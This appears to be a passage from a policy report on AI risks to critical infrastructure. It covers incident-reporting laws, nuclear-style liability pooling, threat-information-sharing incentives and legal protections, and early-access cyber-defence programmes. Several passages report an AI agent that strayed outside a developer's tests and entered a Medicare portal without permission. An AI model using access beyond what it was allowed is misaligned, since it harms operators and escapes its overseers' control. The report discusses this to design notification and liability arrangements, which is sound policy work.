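| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No |
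| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties in force since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" under the Act. Under the voluntary code, 2 days for serious disruption of infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

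Unlike the others, CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffered the incident. CISA plans to use the reports to help victims, spot trends and "warn other potential victims", according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026). So an operator might hear about a stray agent from CISA, after another operator had found and reported it. That would not have worked for the Medicare portal, because its owner had noticed nothing.

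The rule is also late. CISA missed its legal deadline in October 2025 and two later targets. It sent the final text for White House review on 1 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The rule should take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

CISA's draft reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. It would exempt most small businesses but include hospitals and some others regardless of size. It would also let CISA issue subpoenas, which Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) describes as a shift towards enforcement. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that the rule risked becoming another reporting duty on top of the many that already existed.

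The developers' rules have a different weakness because they concentrate on catastrophes. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agent hurt nobody, so that part of the law would not have required a report even if the portal had belonged to a Californian hospital. The European code covers some cyber incidents without injuries, but only serious ones, and Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare incident minor. The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader, but under that bill too the developer would report to officials.

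The developer should tell the affected operator first, because only the operator can fix the vulnerability. A short message would be enough to start with. There are reasons to tell officials first instead, since they can recognise a pattern across many incidents and keep a secret that hundreds of operators could not. The developer could send them a fuller report within 72 hours, which would match the deadlines in New York's law and in CIRCIA. Developers and operators could agree to this without waiting for legislation, and OpenAI told the Sydney inquiry that it had begun to notify affected parties immediately.

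### Who pays for the damage

Early warning limits the damage but does not settle who pays for it. Suppose a developer's agent shuts down a water company's pumps and a hospital has to move its patients. The hospital could sue the water company, the developer, the cloud company that ran the agent and the maker of the pump controllers, and each could spend years blaming the others.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only a fraction of what a severe accident might cost, and equipment makers did not want to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 concentrates the cost on the company that operates the plant. Victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's cover pays for whoever is liable. After a severe enough accident, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims do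 not have to prove that it was careless.

The money comes in two layers. Each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance, up from $450 million before 2024. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 percent for legal costs, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers add up to roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability. Above that limit, under the law, Congress will decide what else to do for the victims. In 2024 Congress extended the Act until the end of 2065.

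Critics call the cap a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not have to insure against the worst accidents they could cause. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than 10 trillion yen (over $60 billion) in compensation since the 2011 disaster, about four times the American limit. A cap also gives a company less reason to spend money on preventing losses it will never have to pay for.

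Defenders reply that the industry funds both layers itself and that victims get paid faster than they would through ordinary lawsuits. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer, and the second has never been used. Defenders also think the subsidy is small. The Congressional Budget Office estimated it in 2008 at about $600,000 per reactor per year, whereas the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell had estimated about $22 million in 1990. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened in the United States, so neither side can settle the argument with data.

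An AI version would first have to define the operator. In the nuclear case, the operator is the company that controls the dangerous equipment. When an agent strays outside a developer's own tests, the operator is clearly the developer. When a power company installs a model and lets it adjust turbines, the power company controls much more of what happens, and it should probably pay unless the developer hid a fault or changed the model without warning. The duties in the table would help a court or an insurer decide such cases because they show what each side agreed to do.

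The shared layer would be harder to copy. Nuclear owners can spread $16 billion over about 95 reactors, but only six companies signed the September accord, so each would owe around $2.7 billion. A newer developer could not afford that, though the largest perhaps could. Insurers also have few past losses to base prices on, and a single faulty model could cause damage at hundreds of operators on the same day. However, the shared layer would give each company a stronger interest in its rivals' precautions, because the company would have to help pay for their accidents. Nuclear companies' mutual insurance works partly on this principle.

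The case for capping liability looks weaker for AI than it did for nuclear power. Congress capped nuclear liability because companies would not build reactors without a cap, whereas AI developers are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars without one. If Congress offered AI developers a cap, it could ask for a lot in return, such as requiring them to carry insurance and to pay victims without proof of fault.

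A compact could not create a cap by itself, because patients and householders who never signed it would keep their right to sue. But a developer could promise the operators that sign that it will pay for investigation and repairs, up to a fixed sum, whenever one of its agents enters their systems without permission. In the Medicare portal case, the developer would have paid for several days of work by the agency's security staff and for the repairs to the portal's code.

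## Will firms share what matters, and under what legal protection

Notification duties apply after something has gone wrong. A compact also depends on information that no law requires anyone to share, such as a developer's discovery that its new model can break into a type of pump controller, or a utility's record of an attack that failed. Industry groups usually say firms withhold this information because they fear lawsuits and regulators. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the main American sharing programme lost almost two-thirds of its participants while its legal protections were fully in force.

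### Why a firm might keep quiet

When a firm reports an attack, other firms get most of the benefit. The reporting firm pays for staff time and lawyers, and risks embarrassment if customers find out.

Suppose ten power companies each discover one attack a year. Reporting it costs a company $50,000 and saves each of the other nine $10,000 in expected losses. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem. One company's yearly result depends on what it does and what the others do:

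| | The other nine report | The other nine stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports | Gains $40,000 | Loses $50,000 |
| The company stays silent | Gains $90,000 | Gains nothing |

If all ten companies report, each ends the year $40,000 better off than if none do. But whatever the others do, a company saves $50,000 by not reporting. If each one considers only its own costs this year, none will report, and together they will miss out on $400,000.

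A safe harbour is a legal promise that information given voluntarily will not be used against the giver in specified ways. If it cut the cost of reporting to $20,000, a company would still save that amount by staying silent, so the safe harbour alone would change nothing. If only contributors could see the others' reports, companies would have a reason to report, because a silent company would lose warnings worth $90,000. However, members could send in worthless reports to qualify. Companies would also report if doing so brought them help worth more than $20,000, such as an analyst's advice on how to remove the intruder.

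Economists made more general versions of this argument when sharing bodies were new. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that sharing lets a firm reach the same level of security for less money. But without some incentive to contribute, each firm tries to free-ride on the others, and all of them spend too little on security. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose added price competition in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, firms gain more from sharing when they are large and when customers can easily switch between them.

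That describes frontier developers much better than water utilities, which are often small and have no local competitors. It suggests developers have good reasons to share with one another. Neither model covers a developer warning a water company, where information mostly flows one way and the developer gets little back except goodwill.

### How information-sharing centres work

In a directive of May 1998, President Clinton encouraged each infrastructure sector to set up an information-sharing centre (ISAC), and banks opened the first one in 1999. A member might send its centre a list of internet addresses from which someone has tried to log in to its network. The centre's analysts check the report, remove the member's name if asked, and add what they know from other members and from government. They then send it out with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, which shows recipients how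 widely they may share it.

Most of the centres run on members' fees. The centre for state and local governments relied on federal money until September 2025 and now charges for membership, which is hardest on the small towns that most need its help.

Auditors have often been disappointed by what the government shares with companies. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that fewer than a third of the companies it surveyed were getting threat information they could act on. Defense Daily attributed this partly to restrictions on what federal agencies could share. Much of what the intelligence agencies know is classified, and few people at operators can read it. CISA maintained security clearances for 1,991 people in the private sector in 2024, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information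 Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

More recent findings are more favorable. GAO's *Implementation of the 2015 Information Sharing Act* (2025) concluded that the Act had helped government and companies share threat information, which they previously had no readily available way to do. Automated Indicator Sharing was one of the tools that followed.

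### Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016, CISA started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free feed of technical signs of an attack, called "indicators", and measures for blocking them. An indicator might be the address of a server that intruders use. The feed is machine-readable, so a bank's computers can block a hostile address automatically. Participants include companies, federal agencies, states, ISACs and foreign governments.

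The inspector general's figures show how unsteady it has been:

| Year | Participants | Of these, outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 188 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
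| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

A federal agency caused most of the collapse in 2022. It had supplied about 9 million indicators and stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues OIG report*. Most of the recovery also came from a single participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024. It supplied 83 percent of that year's indicators in the collection for federal agencies and 89 percent in the public one. It added more than 4 million to each, and if these were largely the same indicators, the yearly total counts them twice.

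The number of participants began to fall before the federal agency left. Half of them left between 2020 and 2021, yet the number of indicators fell by only 18 percent, so those who left had probably contributed little, as one would expect from the example of the ten power companies.

The inspector general mainly blamed CISA's lack of outreach. *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* (FedScoop, 2024) reported that the agency had no strategy for recruiting and retaining organisations that would supply data. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, even while participation was rising. It attributed this to too few contributors, delays in receiving technical standards, and a shortage of staff. Poor information also discourages organisations from contributing, which keeps the quality low.

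For the 2025 audit, the inspector general's staff asked 135 AIS participants for their views, and only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Those interviewed said they found AIS useful, but satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. The service costs about $1 million a month, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. CISA began work on a new recruitment strategy in September 2024 and told the inspector general that it would finish weighing the costs and benefits of AIS by the end of June 2026. It is unclear what CISA concluded.

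Better legal protection would probably not have prevented the decline, since the 2015 Act covered this kind of sharing throughout. AIS also carries information that goes out of date quickly, because an attacker can change servers in minutes. A warning that a new model can exploit a certain controller would stay useful until the owners had fixed the controller.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators", a term that includes software vulnerabilities, with each other and with government. It protects them in four ways:

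- *Lawsuits.* Nobody can successfully sue a company for sharing an indicator in the way the Act allows. Customers can still sue over the breach itself, or over the company's careless security.
- *Antitrust.* Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, though they still cannot use the meetings to fix prices.
- *Public-records requests.* Federal, state and local agencies cannot release the indicators under freedom-of-information laws.
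- *Regulation.* Regulators cannot use the indicators to penalise a company's lawful activities, though they can use them to inform new rules on cyber threats.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. To get the protection from lawsuits when it shares with the government, it generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. This could matter for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse because the Treasury houses it. In July, National Law Review advised companies to check their legal position before sending the clearinghouse anything.

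Congress gave the Act a ten-year term and has struggled to renew it. The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). They were due to end again on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them in a stopgap funding bill, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported. As of early December 2026, the Act is due to expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

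A longer extension is possible. Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will support a long renewal only if it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Senators were still negotiating the text, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). If the package fails, a long extension could still pass later, because Democrats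 will control the committee from January and several of them have backed a ten-year extension without Paul's condition.

### Does the legal protection make a difference?

Thirty-five business associations, including groups for banks, energy companies, hospitals and water utilities, told Congress in November that how quickly defenders share information depends on the Act's legal certainty. An earlier letter from industry associations said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle also depended on the Act.

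The Internet Governance Project's *Defending cyberspace rethinking cybersecurity production in the frontier era* (2026) takes the opposite view, that companies exaggerate the legal danger. It calls the legal obstacles "a myth" because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have long said that legitimate exchanges of technical threat data do not break antitrust law. It argues that companies hold back because government clearinghouses rarely give them anything timely enough to use.

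The lapses are the closest thing to a test of whether the legal protections affect sharing. Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance shares threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is one person's impression of companies that had already agreed to share, and they may have expected Congress to restore the protections soon. But together with the decline of AIS, his account suggests that the Internet Governance Project is right about the value of the feeds. Its argument about antitrust is less useful to a hospital worried that its patients will sue or a bank worried about its regulator.

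Legal doubt may also matter more for AI than for ordinary attacks, because nobody has much experience of what the Act covers for AI. According to Bureaucracy Times, a November 2026 GAO report relayed experts' view that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but he would add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

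If the Act lapses again, companies would still have some protection under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date. Under that law, information that an operator voluntarily gives to the Department of Homeland Security is exempt from public-records requests and cannot be used directly in civil lawsuits. The operator has to ask for this protection when it submits the information, and the 2002 law does not give competitors the same freedom as the Act to share information with each other.

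### Keeping voluntary reports from the public

The leading court case on whether government can keep voluntary reports secret came from nuclear power. The industry's inspection body, INPO, wrote reports on mishaps at plants and gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which agreed not to release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

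Courts at the time applied a 1974 test that treated a company's information as confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington kept this test for information that the government demands, but set an easier one for information that a company gives voluntarily. An agency can withhold voluntary information if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not normally publish its reports, so the NRC could keep them secret.

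The campaigners objected, with good reason, that the NRC had the power to demand the reports, so it could keep them from the public just by requesting them instead. The majority thought an agency could reasonably prefer cooperation to compulsion. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented and would have kept the older test for both kinds of information.

In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to show competitive harm altogether in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An authority in a compact should therefore make that promise in writing, and members should keep their reports private.

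This protection only covers requests from the public. It does not stop the agency from using a report against the company that supplied it. It also means that people who live near a plant may never learn how often things go wrong there. A compact could partly address this by publishing yearly counts and summaries that leave out the companies' names.

### Keeping reports away from punishment

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, narrowly missing a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

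The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip as proof of the report and remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it generally will not fine or suspend someone who reported within ten days, as long as the mistake was inadvertent and the person has had no recent violations. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received about two million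 reports.

The electricity industry's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also enforces the industry's mandatory reliability standards. NERC's policy prohibits the ISAC's staff from telling enforcement staff about possible violations that they learn of through sharing. A power company gets no immunity, since NERC's auditors can still penalise a violation they find themselves, but its voluntary report should not lead them to the violation.

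Each design has a weakness that matters for AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one a report described. NERC's separation of its ISAC from its enforcement staff does not depend on anonymity, so the ISAC can follow up with a company as an attack develops. But both groups work for NERC, and the company has to trust the ISAC's staff not to share its reports with their enforcement colleagues.

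A compact could handle AI agents' near misses the way NASA handles aviation's. A neutral body with no power to punish would collect the reports and remove names, and regulators would promise not to penalise honest mistakes reported promptly. If an agent gets into an operator's network, removing names would do harm, because the operator needs to know whose agent it was. The developer could warn the operator directly and send a copy to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) kept separate from enforcement staff, as the electricity ISAC is at NERC.

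NERC's experience also shows that compulsory reporting can miss many incidents. In 2016, electricity companies reported no cyber incidents under the standard then in force, which counted only those that disrupted or compromised the reliable running of the grid. That year, a Homeland Security team responded to 59 incidents in the wider energy sector.

### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021 so that companies and agencies could plan for and respond to attacks together. Participants talk in shared online channels, which can be much faster than filing formal reports. The JCDC's best-known early success was helping to coordinate the response that December to a serious flaw in Log4j, a software component that a vast number of programs use.

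The JCDC has also done more than most bodies to connect AI developers with government defenders. It ran two exercises on AI incidents in 2024, then produced a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI threats. CISA (2025) said the playbook's processes could help "if adopted". There appears to be no published count of the AI incidents companies have since reported through them, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has adopted them.

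CISA's main problem now is probably capacity. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was sending fewer alerts because it had less money and fewer staff. The White House also left CISA out of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the omission could make it harder for the Force to work with infrastructure operators.

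Operators lost another protected forum when the Department of Homeland Security replaced its council for meetings with infrastructure companies with ANCHOR-CI. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the new charter leaves out the liability protections that had made executives willing to discuss incidents in front of their competitors. A compact that relied on the JCDC would have to provide both staff and legal protection before its members could expect much candour.

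### What developers share with each other

Developers often see attacks that operators cannot. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out most of an espionage campaign. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that Anthropic had found the campaign through its own monitoring, and argued that AI companies should be part of information-sharing arrangements with government.

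The main arrangement for sharing information among developers is the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories that it covers: flaws in frontier models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats to the models, such as attempts to steal or tamper with them; and "capabilities of concern", including the ability to carry out cyberattacks and to act without human control.

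The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, described the Forum's information-sharing scheme as meeting a critical need for information on AI risks to public safety. Its May brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), reported that the Forum was piloting the scheme among six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and had built legal and technical safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. The brief says that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it gives no examples or numbers.

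Operators do not receive the shared information. The Forum said it wanted to add other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments, but it did not mention utilities, banks or hospitals. Warning operators would also be awkward under the rules on permitted use. Members may use what they learn for nine purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and fixing weaknesses in their own systems, but the list does not include passing a warning to a water company. Operators may benefit indirectly, since many use cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

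The agreement and the 2015 Act leave different gaps. This is how they would probably apply to information that operators might need, though lawyers could dispute several of the entries:

| Information | Protected by the 2015 Act? | Covered by the Forum's agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a pump controller's software | Yes | Only if it reveals a dangerous ability of a model |
| The addresses an attacker is using against utilities | Yes | Only if the attacker is also targeting or misusing a frontier model |
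| A developer's agent that got into a utility's network | Probably | Probably, as a capability of concern |
| A test showing that a new model can find controller flaws | Doubtful, unless it identifies a specific flaw | Yes |

The last row matters most for a compact because such a test could warn operators before an attack begins. Under the Forum's agreement, only other developers would receive that warning, and the Act might not protect the company that ran the test if it told a utility.

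The Forum's brief also warns against mixing up voluntary sharing and compulsory reporting. If telling a rival about a problem could trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would tell their rivals less. This concern is sensible and supports a separate channel for near misses. The brief is less convincing when it asks for reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, since waiting for more facts delayed OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal.

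Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress in June that society would need trusted channels for industry to share what it knows about frontier models with the public and policymakers. One pilot connects a developer with a body that serves operators. The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced in September that it was working with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments to explore how AI could improve cyber defence. The pilot could also give OpenAI somewhere to send warnings about its models, if the partners agreed to that.

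### The planned AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. The center could give developers and operators one place to exchange warnings, and so fill much of the gap in information sharing between them.

The government's AI information-sharing center was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters that there was no timetable and that agencies were still reviewing a draft memo on how to set it up, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel the need to create a parallel group. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have launched the center.

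A private body has used the name since October 2025, when it announced its launch in AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). It is separate from the organisation the department is planning, and operators could easily confuse the two.

In November, the Super Intelligence Force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A new centre would face the same choice as the ten power companies. Its members would be more likely to report if they got something valuable in return, such as early notice of what a new model can do to their equipment. Developers would have to supply that notice, so the AI-ISAC's rules should make doing so a condition of their membership.

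### What would settle the question

CISA could test how much legal protection matters with records it probably already has. If fear of lawsuits keeps companies quiet, the number of indicators that American companies sent to AIS should have dropped when the protection lapsed on 1 October 2025 and recovered after it was restored on 12 November. CISA could compare them with foreign participants, whose legal position changed much less. A similar fall in both groups would suggest another cause, such as the government shutdown that also began on 1 October. CISA would have to exclude the one company that supplies most of the data, since an ordinary change in its output could hide changes in everyone else's.

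An ISAC could test whether better information brings in more contributors by giving a random half of its members more detailed warnings for six months and comparing how much each half reported. If the half that received more detail reported no more than the other, the ISAC would have a good case for making contribution a condition of membership.

For AI, the most useful figure would be the time a developer's warning takes to reach an operator that can act on it. The Frontier Model Forum could publish how many reports its members exchange and how many lead to a warning outside the group, without revealing the reports' contents. If members regularly learn of dangers to infrastructure but almost no warnings about them reach operators, a longer extension of the 2015 Act will not be enough, and the developers' own agreement will also have to change.

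## Early access: who gets it, and is there time to use it

Early access is supposed to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have an equally good model. The 2026 programmes gave access mostly to organisations that write software. Far fewer infrastructure operators received it, and an operator that can update its equipment only once a year could not have used much of the extra time.

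### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven other organisations. Partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credit to cover the cost. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven, and the rest were technology and security companies and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave model access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

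In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, choosing them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A water company serving half a million people would fall far below that, but the manufacturer of its controllers might not. Rationing access this way is reasonable because repairing one controller design can protect every plant that uses it.

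The June group included organisations in power, water and health care, but many of the newcomers were software suppliers. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many of its roughly 200 partners are operators.

Anthropic then looked for ways to share the model's results without giving users direct access to it, because a user who can give Mythos instructions might steer it towards an attack. In August the company began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into products that return only finished results, such as patches, as described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

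Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promises most applicants an answer or a request for more information within seven business days. For the highest level, Specialized Access, the company reviews each new organisation in depth with the US government. Glasswing members move to that level without a new review. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access, a test that could count against organisations in some countries.

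A small utility's most practical option is probably to hire a contractor. An approved security firm can apply to run the model on a customer's systems, as long as the customer receives only the findings or the repaired code. The utility then doesn't have to meet Anthropic's security requirements itself, though it still has to pay the contractor.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started with a similar group. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants in April. Eight were banks or investment firms, nine were technology or security companies, and none were utilities or hospitals.

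By September OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's mainstream models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for more sensitive work. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) mentions security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement agencies among the users, but does not give the number of critical infrastructure operators.

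In that announcement, OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, mostly for defenders with little money, with priority for water systems and electric grids. It wants recipients to use the access within six months. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), OpenAI's pilot with the information-sharing centre for state and local governments will train staff at water systems and public bodies, though the size of the first group is unknown. Participants in OpenAI's second meeting for utilities together serve more than half the US population, but attending did not necessarily give them access.

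Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out in June. Both companies have a commercial interest in the choice, since the partners they trust with early access may later become customers. In a compact, operators and authorities could help write the access criteria and hear appeals from organisations that a developer turned down.

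### Flaws found and flaws repaired

The companies' own figures for open-source software show that repair is much slower than discovery.

| Programme | Date in 2026 | Flaws or issues | Repairs | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serious flaws only | 22 May | 530 reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, all flaws | 2 November | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | October | 858 identified | 143 fixes accepted | 17% |

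The rows measure different things, so they don't show which company did better. One accepted fix might also deal with several issues.

Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without that review. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

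OpenAI pays security researchers to check findings and prepare fixes before maintainers see them. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by Trail of Bits, the security company that runs the scheme with OpenAI, reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that by October the researchers had written 263 patches and maintainers had accepted a little over half.

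Organisations that control their own code can fix flaws much faster than most operators, who have to wait for their equipment's manufacturer to supply a fix. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the company's headline counts with its public list of findings after almost five months. The headline count was 421 repaired flaws, but he found only 202 on the list. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check his count against the public list. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s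 Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but it could let an independent auditor examine the full records. Operators would benefit even more from a count of the affected devices that have been patched. Neither company publishes one, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed the patches it counts.

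### Access outside the United States

Foreign banks that wanted access to Mythos needed the US government's agreement as well as Anthropic's. Payment Expert (2026) reports that US officials intervened on national security grounds after Anthropic had spent weeks talking to European banks.

Japan negotiated with Washington through its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in May and then announced a working group of officials and banks, according to FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model*. A source told Reuters that Japan's three largest banks would have access within about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*.

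Britain waited longer, although its AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested the model. On 29 May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that British banks still lacked access (Reuters, carried by teiss as *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). According to Euronext, only a very small number of banks in Britain had it in mid-July, most of them local operations of American lenders. By then Anthropic had begun to offer Mythos 5 abroad. Britain's experience shows that an authority can have early access for months without its country's operators getting any.

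Some foreign banks turned to a competitor, OpenAI, which gave access to banks in the European Union and Canada, and then in Britain and Japan, according to Cyber Daily. AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos performed similarly in its tests, so these banks may have lost little.

National cyber agencies provided another route to early access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced partnerships in June with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU bodies including the cyber agency ENISA. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA had also received Mythos, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, then confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks the team had seen,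 according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Such work can help every operator that uses the product, including those unaware of the programme.

There is much less evidence about foreign utilities. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to protect civilian infrastructure. Anthropic's June expansion covered the power and water sectors and many countries, but the company did not say which countries the utilities were in.

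### Microsoft's partners

Early access to a list of unrepaired flaws works only if recipients keep it secret. Microsoft has tested this since 2008 through its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies technical details of flaws before it releases the patches. Some companies get the details a day ahead, and the most trusted get them up to about two weeks ahead. This lets them update their products to detect attacks by the time the patch comes out.

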